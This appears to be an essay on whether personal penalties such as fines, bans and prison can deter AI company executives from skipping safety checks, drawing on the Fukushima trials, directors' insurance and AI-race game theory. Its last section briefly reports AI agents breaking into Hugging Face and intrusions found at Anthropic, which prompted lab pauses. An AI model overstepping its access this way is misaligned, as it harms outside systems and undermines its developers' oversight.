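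On June 6, 2025, the High Court overturned the award. The victims still have a claim against TEPCO, which is liable for nuclear damage regardless of fault. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that on January 22, 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine lawsuits by evacuees, in which lower courts had ordered TEPCO to pay and rejected claims against the government. But TEPCO has relied on state money to pay compensation. According to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026), Japan's Board of Audit expects the state to recover this money no earlier than fiscal 2050, and 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is.

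#### What counts as a warning

JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the District Court found the 2002 assessment scientifically credible. The High Court, however, found that it did not give management enough reason to expect a tsunami of that size.

The evidence supported both readings, so an executive who wanted to wait could find a number to justify it. In March 2003 the research headquarters graded the reliability of its own forecast and gave both the location and the probability of the earthquake a C, meaning "somewhat low". Cabinet Office officials had been reluctant to see the forecast published and persuaded the headquarters to add a warning about its uncertainty. But when civil engineers surveyed experts in 2004, the seismologists gave an average weight of 60 percent to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere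 along the trench, and 40 percent to the view that they would not happen off Fukushima. A separate calculation for TEPCO, using a method that was still experimental, put the chance of a 10-meter tsunami at one reactor at slightly less than one in 100,000 per year.

The judges also had to decide what the executives had been told. At a February 2008 meeting attended by TEPCO's president, staff handed out slides that raised the expected tsunami height from 5.5 meters to at least 7.7. A manager later told prosecutors that the people present had approved the plan to respond. The executives denied that anyone had explained the slides to them. The High Court found that someone had explained the slides, but that nobody had approved the plan. The minutes recorded no instructions, and the manager was a suspect when he gave his statement, so he had a possible motive to shift the blame. The Citizens'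 Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, disagrees and accuses the executives in its *News Watch* of delaying and rejecting measures they had already approved.

#### The criminal trial

Tokyo prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. A citizens' review panel voted twice to overrule them, and in February 2016 court-appointed lawyers indicted Katsumata, Muto and the former vice president Ichiro Takekuro for professional negligence causing death and injury. The charges covered 44 deaths, mostly of patients evacuated from a hospital, and 13 injuries from explosions at the plant. The District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdicts in January 2023. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on March 5, 2025, and they became final on March 11, 14 years after the disaster. The Japan Times (2025) noted that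 nobody had been held criminally responsible for it.

The reasoning matters more for AI than the outcome. The prosecution argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until they had dealt with the risk, not that TEPCO could have finished a seawall in time. The courts replied that a more drastic precaution requires a stronger warning. Because the plant supplied a large share of the region's electricity, shutting it down would have been justified only if the executives had been aware of a realistic possibility that a tsunami would rise above the 10-meter ground. The courts found the forecast too uncertain to make them aware of one.

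Maeda (2025), a Japanese scholar of criminal law, considers this conventional and correct in his commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*. He compares it with the 2005 derailment of a JR West commuter train, which killed 106 people and injured around 500. Prosecutors argued that the railway's leadership should have installed automatic brakes on the curve. The Supreme Court rejected the case in 2017 because no law had required the brakes there, most railways had not installed them on curves, and nobody in the company had thought this curve was more dangerous than others. Knowledge that a train will derail if the driver goes much too fast was not enough for a conviction.

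AI executives could use every part of that defense. Few laws say which precautions a developer must take, and rivals may not take them either. Everyone in the industry knows in general terms that a powerful model could do terrible harm, much as everyone at JR West knew that speeding trains derail. Withholding the model is often the most reliable precaution, but it is expensive, so an executive would need a strong warning before she could be blamed for not doing it. An executive who skips a one-month test is easier to convict, because the test is a cheap and specific precaution. But a prosecutor would still have to show what she knew about that model's danger without the test that would have revealed it.

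In a separate opinion, Supreme Court Justice Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution might have had a case if it had accused the executives of failing to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government. The prosecution would still have had to prove that this failure caused the deaths, but the argument would have been about whether someone submitted a document rather than about seismology.

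*東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a protest against the civil ruling by Japan's Green Party (緑の党グリーンズジャパン), quotes the High Court as saying that the executives should bear a great "social responsibility". The court did not order them to pay damages.

### How the penalty moves to someone else

Even if the shareholders had won and the award had been small enough to pay, the executives might not have paid it themselves. Companies routinely indemnify their executives for legal costs and damages, and buy directors' and officers' insurance for what they cannot indemnify.

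In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company may pay a director's legal costs, damages and settlement when an outsider sues her, if she acted in good faith. It may even pay a criminal fine if she also had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was unlawful. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, as they did at TEPCO, the company may pay her legal costs but not the damages or a settlement, because that money would go to the company itself. But it may buy insurance for her even against losses that it may not cover itself.

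Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware on Boeing's behalf, claiming that the board had failed to monitor aircraft safety. Such claims are very difficult to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgment. In September 2021 the court allowed the central claim to go ahead. Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, and the court approved the settlement in early 2022. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to changes such as adding a director with experience in aviation safety. The settlement benefited the company, but it is a weak deterrent to other boards because the directors accused of ignoring safety did not have to pay.

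Directors' insurance usually excludes fraud and deliberate crime, but typically only once a court has reached a final judgment. A director who settles keeps her coverage, which gives both her and the shareholders suing her a strong reason to settle, since the insurance may be the only sum large enough to be worth winning.

In Shavell's model, people with few assets would not buy this coverage for themselves. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium would cover losses he could never have paid. An executive whose company pays the premium doesn't have this problem. Whether insurance makes her careless depends on whether the insurer can check her precautions and charge more when they are missing. Insurers can easily confirm that a factory has installed a safety device, but they can't easily judge how well a utility trains its operators. An AI company's insurer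 could probably confirm that a test took place, but would struggle to judge whether it was any good.

Polinsky and Shavell would let employees insure themselves or accept indemnification from the company, as long as the employee's liability and the company's liability add up to the whole harm. The company and the employee would then bear the full cost of any carelessness that the protection encourages, so they would agree to it only if it was worth that cost. In a catastrophe the two together cannot pay for the harm, so part of the cost of protecting the executive falls on the victims, who had no say in the agreement.

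A higher salary weakens deterrence less than indemnification does. In the example with the $100,000 fine, the company raised the employee's pay by about $1,000 to compensate her for the risk, and she still took care. She gets the extra pay whether or not there is an accident, and if there is one she still loses $100,000. With indemnification, she receives the money only if she is punished, so it cancels the punishment.

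### The penalties that stay

A legislature can forbid companies to pay their executives' fines. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, does this for fines that courts impose under it. Insurance can also be restricted. Shavell mentions that the Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would weaken deterrence, and that American courts may refuse to enforce insurance that protects conduct contrary to public policy. The frontier AI laws do not need a ban on reimbursement yet, because they do not fine executives. A law that did would need one, but the ban would be hard to enforce, since a board could reimburse an executive through a bonus and give another reason for it.

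An industry ban is harder for the company to neutralize, and it may require less proof than a prison sentence if a regulator can impose it under civil rules.

The company also cannot serve a prison sentence for her, although it can help her avoid one by paying for her lawyers. In the earlier example, she is worth $1 billion, skipping the check adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, and prosecutors win half their cases. Her expected loss is then $5 million, even if a conviction takes her whole fortune, against a gain of $20 million from skipping the check. The threat of prison has to make up the other $15 million, so she must dread a sentence as much as losing another $3 billion. She may well dread a long sentence that much, because many people would give up almost anything to avoid one. If prosecutors won one case in ten, she would have to dread it as much as losing $19 billion.

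The Fukushima trials suggest that one in ten could be optimistic for a harm that nobody has seen before, and that any penalty could take a very long time to arrive. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a penalty 14 years away counts for about a quarter as much as an immediate one. Katsumata, the most senior of the three defendants, died at 84 before the final verdict, and the court dismissed the case against him the following month.

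## How does the likely penalty compare with what the executive stands to gain?

The likely financial penalty is tiny compared with what the head of a frontier developer could gain by releasing a model early. Prison may be different, because a very rich person might give up a lot of money to avoid even a small chance of it.

### What the heads of the companies own

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held about 240.6 million shares beforehand, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. He and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $250 million worth, according to WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* The shares rose 8 percent on December 3 to close at $121.04, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. At that price, the rest of his stake would be worth about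 $29 billion, including about $2 billion from that day's rise.

The seven founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each has pledged 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy, which would leave Amodei with about $6 billion. The founders' voting power is larger than their share of the profits. A single share gives a company they run 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights, according to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026). But a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

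xAI no longer exists as a separate company. SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026 and listed in June. Elon Musk owns 48.4 percent of SpaceX if one counts restricted shares and options, as Lautier, in *Fortune d'Elon Musk*, does. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his share of the equity at about 42 percent before the listing. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, expected him to have about 82.4 percent of the votes afterward. Forbes estimated his whole fortune at $904.6 billion on December 3, according to Inc. Russia. A few days earlier it had grown by $39.3 billion in a single day, as Fakti's *Elon Musk Gets $39 Billion Richer in One Day* reports.

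The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to halt the building of AI data centers, lists the fortune of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as $214 billion in March 2026. It does not separate his Meta shares from his other assets.

Sam Altman of OpenAI is the exception, with no direct stake in the company and a reported salary of around $76,000 a year, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. His wealth comes mostly from other investments, including Reddit, Stripe and the fusion company Helion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had urged him to take shares, and Brockman's own stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Altman now says he should have listened. OpenAI is not listed, and Altman has ruled out going public in 2026, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

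The $20 million gain in the running example is modest compared with these holdings. If a month's head start raised Anthropic's share price by one percent, Amodei's stake would grow by $290 million. A rise of less than $50 million in SpaceX's value, about 0.003 percent, would be enough for Musk to gain $20 million.

### One chance in a thousand

In an illustrative case, releasing early adds $20 million to the value of the executive's shares. Skipping the check adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and if one occurs, she has a one in ten chance of being convicted. The chance that her decision leads to punishment is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. At that probability, a $1 million fine, the most a company can owe for one violation of SB 53, has an expected cost of $1,000.

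To deter her, the penalty must therefore feel like a loss of at least g / (q × c), where g is her gain, q is the added chance of catastrophe, and c is the chance that she is convicted if one occurs. In this example, that is $20 billion. The table shows the result of changing one number at a time.

| What changes | Chance of punishment | Weight of a $1 million fine | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
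| Nothing | 0.1% | $1,000 | $20 billion |
| Gain is $2 million | 0.1% | $1,000 | $2 billion |
| Gain is $290 million | 0.1% | $1,000 | $290 billion |
| Skipping adds 0.1 points of risk | 0.01% | $100 | $200 billion |
| Skipping adds 10 points of risk | 1% | $10,000 | $2 billion |
| Conviction after one catastrophe in two | 0.5% | $5,000 | $4 billion |
| Conviction after every catastrophe | 1% | $10,000 | $2 billion |
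| Punishment for skipping the check, half the time | 50% | $500,000 | $40 million |

Even if prosecutors won every case, the executive would have to face a $2 billion loss to be deterred, because skipping the check makes no difference 99 times out of 100. The required loss falls to an amount a court could collect from many executives only in the last row, where the state does not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

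The added risk is also the number she is most likely to get wrong. An executive about to release a model usually thinks it is safe. If she believes that skipping the check adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk, deterring her would take a $2 trillion loss, more than twice Musk's fortune. People like Amodei, who publicly warn of catastrophe, ought to assume a larger added risk, but they can believe that AI in general is dangerous and still think their own next model is safe.

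If the wait were as long as the one after Fukushima, the $20 billion would become about $76 billion at the same 10 percent discount rate.

A negligence rule strengthens deterrence somewhat. Suppose the model has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the executive runs the check and a 4 percent chance if she skips it. If courts convict regardless of care, she risks conviction either way, so only the extra percentage point affects her choice. If they convict only executives who skipped the check, and cannot tell which catastrophes it would have prevented, skipping it exposes her to conviction for the full 4 percent risk. Her chance of punishment then rises to 0.4 percent, and the loss needed to deter her falls to $5 billion. That loss would stay at $20 billion if prosecutors had to prove that the check would have prevented this particular disaster.

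All this leaves out what the catastrophe would do to her shares. An executive who has $29 billion in her company and expects a catastrophe to wipe it out loses $290 million on average by adding one percentage point of risk. That is far more than $20 million, and the loss doesn't depend on a court, so her own stake would deter her much more than the law does.

A larger stake in the company increases the executive's potential gain as well as her potential loss. If releasing early raises the share price by 2 percent and adds one percentage point to the chance that the shares become worthless, she gains on average whether she owns $1 billion or $100 billion of them. Releasing early is profitable for her on average if the percentage gain in the company's value exceeds the added chance of losing it.

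The comparison becomes more favorable to the risk if she can sell some of her shares before the disaster.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

When these two investment banks collapsed in 2008, many people assumed that the collapse had also ruined the executives who ran them, and concluded that the executives' pay could not have encouraged them to gamble.

*The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, adds up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman received from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. The total was about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman, or an average of $280 million and $200 million per executive. Cash bonuses made up more than $300 million of the total at Bear Stearns and more than $150 million at Lehman, and nobody took them back after the banks collapsed. The totals were much larger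 than the value of the shares the executives had owned at the start of the period, so the executives came out well ahead even though shareholders were nearly wiped out.

The authors concluded only that one cannot rule out the possibility that the pay encouraged excessive risk.

The main reply is Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz's *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), which studied a much larger group of banks. It found that chief executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis and lost enormous amounts in it. James Cayne, the chairman of Bear Stearns, for example, had owned shares worth around $1 billion at their peak and sold them for $61 million in March 2008. The paper also found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better, with some evidence that they did worse.

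Both findings can be true, since Cayne lost most of a fortune and was still very rich. For deterrence, the reply is at least as discouraging as the original study. Executives who saw the collapse coming and sold everything would at least have shown that they respond to risks they understand. Instead, these executives kept hundreds of millions of dollars in companies that were about to fail, presumably because they thought failure was very unlikely. They would have weighed a threat of punishment with the same mistaken beliefs. If the chance of losing $900 million did not make Cayne more careful, a fine might not have either.

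AI executives could cash out in a similar way. If Amodei sold the $250 million of shares that he planned to, he has more than twelve times the gain in the example, and a fall in Anthropic's share price can't reduce it. His remaining shares are harder to sell. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market report, reports that the founders and large shareholders can't sell for up to a year after the listing. That rule is meant to protect the share price from a flood of sales, and it will expire long before anyone knows whether the models now in development are safe. A court could still take the cash after a conviction, so selling protects an executive more from a fall in the share price than from legal penalties.

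Because Altman has no shares, he would gain nothing directly from a higher valuation, so in the simplest version of the calculation any personal penalty would deter him from taking a risk to raise it. But he would also lose nothing directly if a catastrophe destroyed the company. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair that if the share price drops, "then it falls". He might still gain influence from an early release, or the satisfaction of getting there first, and it is difficult to compare a fine with those.

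### What a ban or a ruined reputation costs

A ten-year ban from the AI industry would cost Altman about $760,000 in salary. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ban, his expected loss is $760. Amodei would lose his job but keep his shares, and even if the law forced him to sell them, he would still be paid for them.

A ban might cost some executives pay that depends on future events. Musk will receive another billion SpaceX shares if the company establishes a colony of a million people on Mars, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. At early November's prices, those shares would be worth around $130 billion. If he would forfeit them by leaving the company, the expected cost of a ban to him would be that sum multiplied by the chance that the colony ever exists, which most people would consider small.

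The loss of control is harder to value, but there are hints that these executives would mind it a great deal. Lautier notes that Musk borrows against his shares when he needs cash, because selling many of them would reduce his voting power. Anthropic's founders set up a share that is worth nothing as an investment, purely to keep their votes. Altman has run OpenAI for seven years for a salary he could have earned in many ordinary jobs. None of these examples shows how much money control is worth to them. Musk also has a financial reason not to sell, since large sales would depress the value of his remaining shares, and Altman, who now calls his decision a mistake, did not know early on how much he was turning down.

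If the chance of a ban is one in a thousand, avoiding it would have to be worth $20 billion to the executive for the ban alone to deter her. If a regulator caught and banned half of those who skipped the check, that figure would fall to $40 million. Someone who thinks she is building the most important technology in history would probably pay more than that to stay involved. So a ban could be a strong deterrent, but only if regulators impose it often enough, which means acting before a catastrophe.

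The executive can lose her reputation without being convicted. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, 2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for misleading company accounts. By the end of the enforcement process, 93 percent had lost their jobs and 28 percent had faced criminal charges. If a catastrophe always ruined the executive's reputation, the chance of that penalty would be one percent, ten times the chance of a conviction. It would deter her if she valued her reputation at $2 billion.

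That is still a lot, but she might not lose it all. Most of the managers in that study had boards that could dismiss them, while no shareholder can outvote Musk. The public also may not blame the person at the top for a disaster that several companies' models could have caused.

Near misses seem to bring even smaller penalties. WOKV attributes some of the recent public concern about catastrophic risk to security incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic still sold its shares for $83 in November, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. A founder can therefore have such incidents on the record and become a multibillionaire a few months later. Reputation may still matter, because the company was growing so fast that investors might have paid even more without the incidents. Anthropic may also have gained some credit for disclosing them.

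Tsetis thinks that reputation and legal liability reinforce each other. He writes that a personally liable executive will slow down even when money is at stake "because your name is attached to what happens next." This is plausible for a trial, which is public and names one person. It suggests that a prosecution can hurt an executive even if the jury acquits her, so she is more likely to face some penalty than to be convicted.

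### What would she pay to avoid prison?

The best reply to the $20 billion figure is that it makes the threat of prison look weaker than it is, because no one can imagine a sentence that feels like losing $20 billion. An easier question, using the same arithmetic, is whether the executive would give up $20 million to eliminate a one in a thousand chance of going to prison.

For someone with $29 billion, $20 million is 0.07 percent of her wealth, which is equivalent to $35 for a person with $50,000 in savings. For Musk, the equivalent is about a dollar. Most people with $50,000 would surely pay $35 to remove a one in a thousand chance of spending years in prison. If money means less to people who have more of it, a $20 million gain hardly matters to the very rich while prison still does, so they should be easier to deter from pursuing that gain than anyone else.

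Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to her satisfaction. On that assumption, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fine would deter an executive worth $29 billion from taking the $20 million if the fine took half her fortune. Deterring an executive worth $1 billion would take a fine that left her with about $2.50. That fine takes almost everything she has, so it could hardly be larger, but her dread of prison isn't limited by her wealth.

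The rich may also have more to lose in prison. Becker's measure includes both lost earnings and the value of lost freedom. A founder loses little in earnings, because her shares keep rising while she is in prison, but the value of her freedom could be huge. She loses years in which she could have done almost anything, including running the company during what she may think is the decisive period in its history, and she cannot buy those years back.

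People may also give small chances of disaster more weight than they deserve. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimates the size of this effect from experiments in which people chose between gambles. For losses, it estimates that people give a chance of one in a thousand about as much weight as someone who calculated averages would give a chance of one in 120. That would reduce the $20 billion to about $2.4 billion. But those experiments used modest, hypothetical sums, and Tversky and Kahneman had pointed out in 1979 that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events altogether. An executive may do the same if her lawyers tell her that nobody has ever gone to prison for this.

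The argument about dread is strongest for small gains. If releasing early raises the share price by one percent, the executive with $29 billion gains $290 million. In proportion to wealth, that is like offering $500 to the person with $50,000 to accept a one in a thousand chance of prison. Some people would refuse, but plenty would accept, particularly if they thought the true chance was lower. If the share price rises by 10 percent, the equivalent offer is $5,000. The threat of prison can probably deter a billionaire from cutting a corner for money she would barely notice, but it is much less likely to stop her when the release could decide whether her company leads the industry.

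## Does competition between AI companies cancel the threat?

An executive who wants to skip a safety check can tell herself that if she waits, a rival will release something equally dangerous. If that is true, waiting loses her the lead and protects nobody. This reasoning can remove the restraint that comes from fear of a shared disaster. It doesn't remove a penalty that only she would suffer, but that penalty must be larger to stop her.

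### Why the disaster drops out

David Tan, a finance scholar, works this out formally in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. Two rivals are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the thinking people do. Each has to decide whether to deploy its system first. The model has five quantities:

- V is the value of the prize for deploying a safe system.
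- I is the cost of deploying.
- π is the probability that the system turns out to be safe.
- D is the loss that each rival suffers if it does not.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser.

Whoever deploys first can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. Whoever goes second can expect SπV − (1 − π)D, because holding back does not protect them from a disaster that hits everyone. Both amounts include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when they are compared. Going first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is larger than I. If the winner takes everything, S is zero and going first is better whenever V is larger than I/π.

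Tan compares this threshold with two others. The figures in the last column are for I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and S = 0.

| The prize at which | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| going first beats going second (preemption) | I/π | 12.5 |
| going first beats nobody deploying (break-even) | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 62.5 |
| the two rivals together gain (social) | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | 112.5 |

Suppose the prize is 40. Going first is worth −18 on average: 32 from the prize, minus 40 for the disaster, minus the cost of 10. Going second is worth −40. Each rival therefore rushes to go first, even though it expects a net loss and would never go ahead if it were alone. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens, here 12.5 to 62.5, the "suicide region". If the disaster were five times as bad, going first would be worth −178 and going second −200. Going first would still be better by 22, and the region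 would extend to 262.5.

Nuclear deterrence differs because a country that doesn't strike first can survive, so the losses from a war still count against striking. With the same figures, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 62.5.

The social threshold of 112.5 is probably too low, because it includes only the two rivals' losses. If eight other parties with no stake in the prize would also lose 200 each in the disaster, deploying would be worthwhile overall only for a prize above 512.5.

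### A penalty that only the deployer pays

A legal penalty K on whoever deploys a system that turns out to be unsafe doesn't cancel, because a rival who holds back never pays it. The preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)K)/π. A penalty of 100 raises it from 12.5 to 37.5, a penalty of 200 raises it to the break-even level of 62.5, and a penalty of 400 raises it to 112.5. Tan shows that, in general, reaching his social threshold takes a penalty of twice D, which is 400 here. He accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, but any smaller penalty still narrows the range in which rivals rush.

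These figures apply only if punishment always follows an unsafe deployment. If it followed only one time in twenty, the penalty would have to be 2,000 to deter as much as a guaranteed penalty of 100.

Tan doubts that liability alone can stop the race if the loser really loses everything, because the leader may accept the penalty in order to win. With a prize of 500, going first beats going second by 390, and the penalty after an unsafe deployment would have to reach 1,950 to cancel that advantage. Yet a prize of 500 is too small to justify the risk to all ten parties in the example above.

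Personal penalties have one advantage against competitive pressure. Most of the gains from winning go to the company and its shareholders, but the executive alone serves a prison sentence, so the sentence only has to outweigh what winning is worth to her. Winning may still be worth a great deal to a founder who wants to be the person who built AGI.

### Believing that one's rivals are more dangerous

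In the calculations so far, both rivals are equally likely to build a safe system. But an executive may think her company is more careful. If she believes her system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and her rival's has only a 70 percent chance, letting the rival go first adds 0.1 × D, or 20, to her expected loss. Tan calls this extra loss the saviour premium. It lowers her preemption threshold to (10 − 20)/0.8, or −12.5. She would go first even if the prize were worthless, because she thinks doing so reduces the risk to everyone, including herself.

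The disaster affects her calculation again, but now the more she fears it, the more willing she is to deploy. If D were 1,000, the threshold would fall to −112.5. With D at 200, a belief that she is just five percentage points safer than her rival is enough to bring the threshold to zero. Raising it back to 62.5 would require a penalty of 250 instead of 200.

AI executives give reasons of this kind. According to Tan's summary of their public positions, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to the misaligned systems he expected from OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman has described AGI led by the democratic United States as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. These arguments support taking part in the race but don't commit anyone to skipping a safety check. Two companies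 that each consider the other reckless can't both be right, but in the model both hurry.

The same thinking has already changed one company's policy. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic explained the decision in terms of what happens when one developer pauses and others do not.

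### Would the rival really go ahead?

The disaster drops out of her calculation only if the rival is certain to deploy when she holds back. If the rival instead deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does, her threshold is (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π. This is 12.5 when q is 1, 37.5 when she thinks the rival is equally likely to deploy or hold back, and 62.5 when q is 0.

A law that threatens every company's chief executive therefore deters each of them in two ways. She fears the penalty herself, and because her rival is less likely to deploy, she again has a reason to fear the disaster. In the example, a penalty of 100 raises the threshold to 37.5, and so does a 50% chance that the rival does not deploy. Together they raise it to 62.5.

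Whether to skip a one-month check is also a smaller decision than whether to deploy at all. Suppose the check would raise the chance of a safe system from 80 to 81 percent and the prize is 40. If the rival doesn't deploy during that month, waiting improves her expected result from −18 to −15.6. If the rival does, her expected result is −40. Waiting is therefore better if the rival has less than about a 10 percent chance of deploying that month. With a worse disaster, where D is 1,000, she should wait unless that chance is above about 32 percent. A worse disaster makes her more willing to wait in this example, which matches the intuition that Tan's result seemed to contradict. Tan calculates his thresholds with the chance of a safe system fixed at the moment of deployment, and he leaves the question of when to deploy to later work.

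Other models try to explain the rival's behaviour. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of getting AGI first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c.

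A country that accelerates while the other keeps to the baseline has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). Mutual restraint is stable if c is larger than this gain. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 24. The table gives a country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| What the rival does | Hold back (c = 10) | Accelerate (c = 10) | Hold back (c = 40) | Accelerate (c = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
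| Holds back | 60 | 74 | 60 | 44 |
| Accelerates | 26 | 50 | −4 | 20 |

When c is 10, accelerating is always better for each country, even though both would prefer mutual restraint (60) to mutual racing (50). This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, each country does best by matching the other. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, and the countries need some way to convince each other that they are holding back.

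The advantage of accelerating against a rival that accelerates is 24 whether c is 10 or 40, so the cancellation Tan describes also appears in the bottom row of the RAND model. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. The algebra can't establish that claim, because it is about how rivals behave.

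If c is 10 in the RAND example, adding a personal penalty worth more than 14 for the side that accelerates makes mutual restraint stable. A penalty worth more than 24 makes holding back the better choice even against a rival that races, regardless of the size of the shared disaster. A threat can therefore help even if it is too small to make one side hold back against a racing rival, provided that the rival faces it too.

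The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes a similar case against the slogan that nobody can stop. It calculates how likely loss of control must be for each side to prefer a mutual pause to building alone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, however bad it would be to lose the race. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10 percent, so by their own estimates a pause might be in their interest if they trusted their rivals to join it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also treats trust as the main difficulty, and calls the race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma.

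### Companies, states and the people who run them

The players in both Tan's model and the RAND report are countries, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies. A government that believes it is in a winner-takes-all race with another state has little reason to imprison an executive whose company is winning that race. If the US government sees its competition with China this way, the weak point of personal deterrence is the government's willingness to carry out the threat. An American law would also not deter Chinese executives, so it could lower q only for rivals within its reach.

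Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing companies in a setting with no government and no penalty. Each company chooses how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the more capable AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Whether the companies race depends on how large that risk is. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's profits at a rate of 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 20 percent, that safety advances at half that speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If that risk is below 5 percent a year, the companies can't sustain a slower pace. Between 5 and 15 percent, both racing and keeping a slower pace are stable. Above 15 percent, permanent racing is no longer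 stable, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. So in this model a sufficiently dangerous technology restrains selfish companies, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion. The results differ mainly because these companies can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other, whereas Tan's rivals make one final choice.

A personal penalty might matter most in the middle range. In one example from the model, a company with a slight lead over a rival that always races would get a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by pausing until the rival caught up. The leader would pause instead if a penalty for refusing reduced the value of racing by 2 percent. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, and according to the paper, pacing would be easier if they minded the harm to everyone else.

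Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can develop a model internally for months before anyone sees it, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing breaks down once that delay is long enough. An executive might be willing to wait for her rivals but be unable to tell whether they are waiting.

Having more than two companies also makes things worse. Tan argues that the disaster cancels out with any number of rivals. If each rival has a 30 percent chance of going ahead, the executive's threshold is 47.5 with one rival. With four independent rivals, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 76 percent, and the threshold falls to 24.5.

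Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything, which fits the present market poorly. Anthropic reached a valuation of about $2 trillion while OpenAI was also growing. If the loser keeps a quarter of the prize, the preemption threshold in the example doubles to 25, and if the loser keeps 44 percent, it reaches the social level of 112.5. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize as well as penalizing the deployer. He would answer the market evidence by saying that AGI, unlike today's products, will let its owner dominate everyone else. An executive who believes this about her next model may ignore a penalty that would have stopped her a year earlier.

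### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 two leading companies slowed down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. On August 7 OpenAI also slowed the release of its model Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and Axios thought this might be a first for a frontier lab.

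Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. The pauses followed the intrusions it had found in its own records and a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

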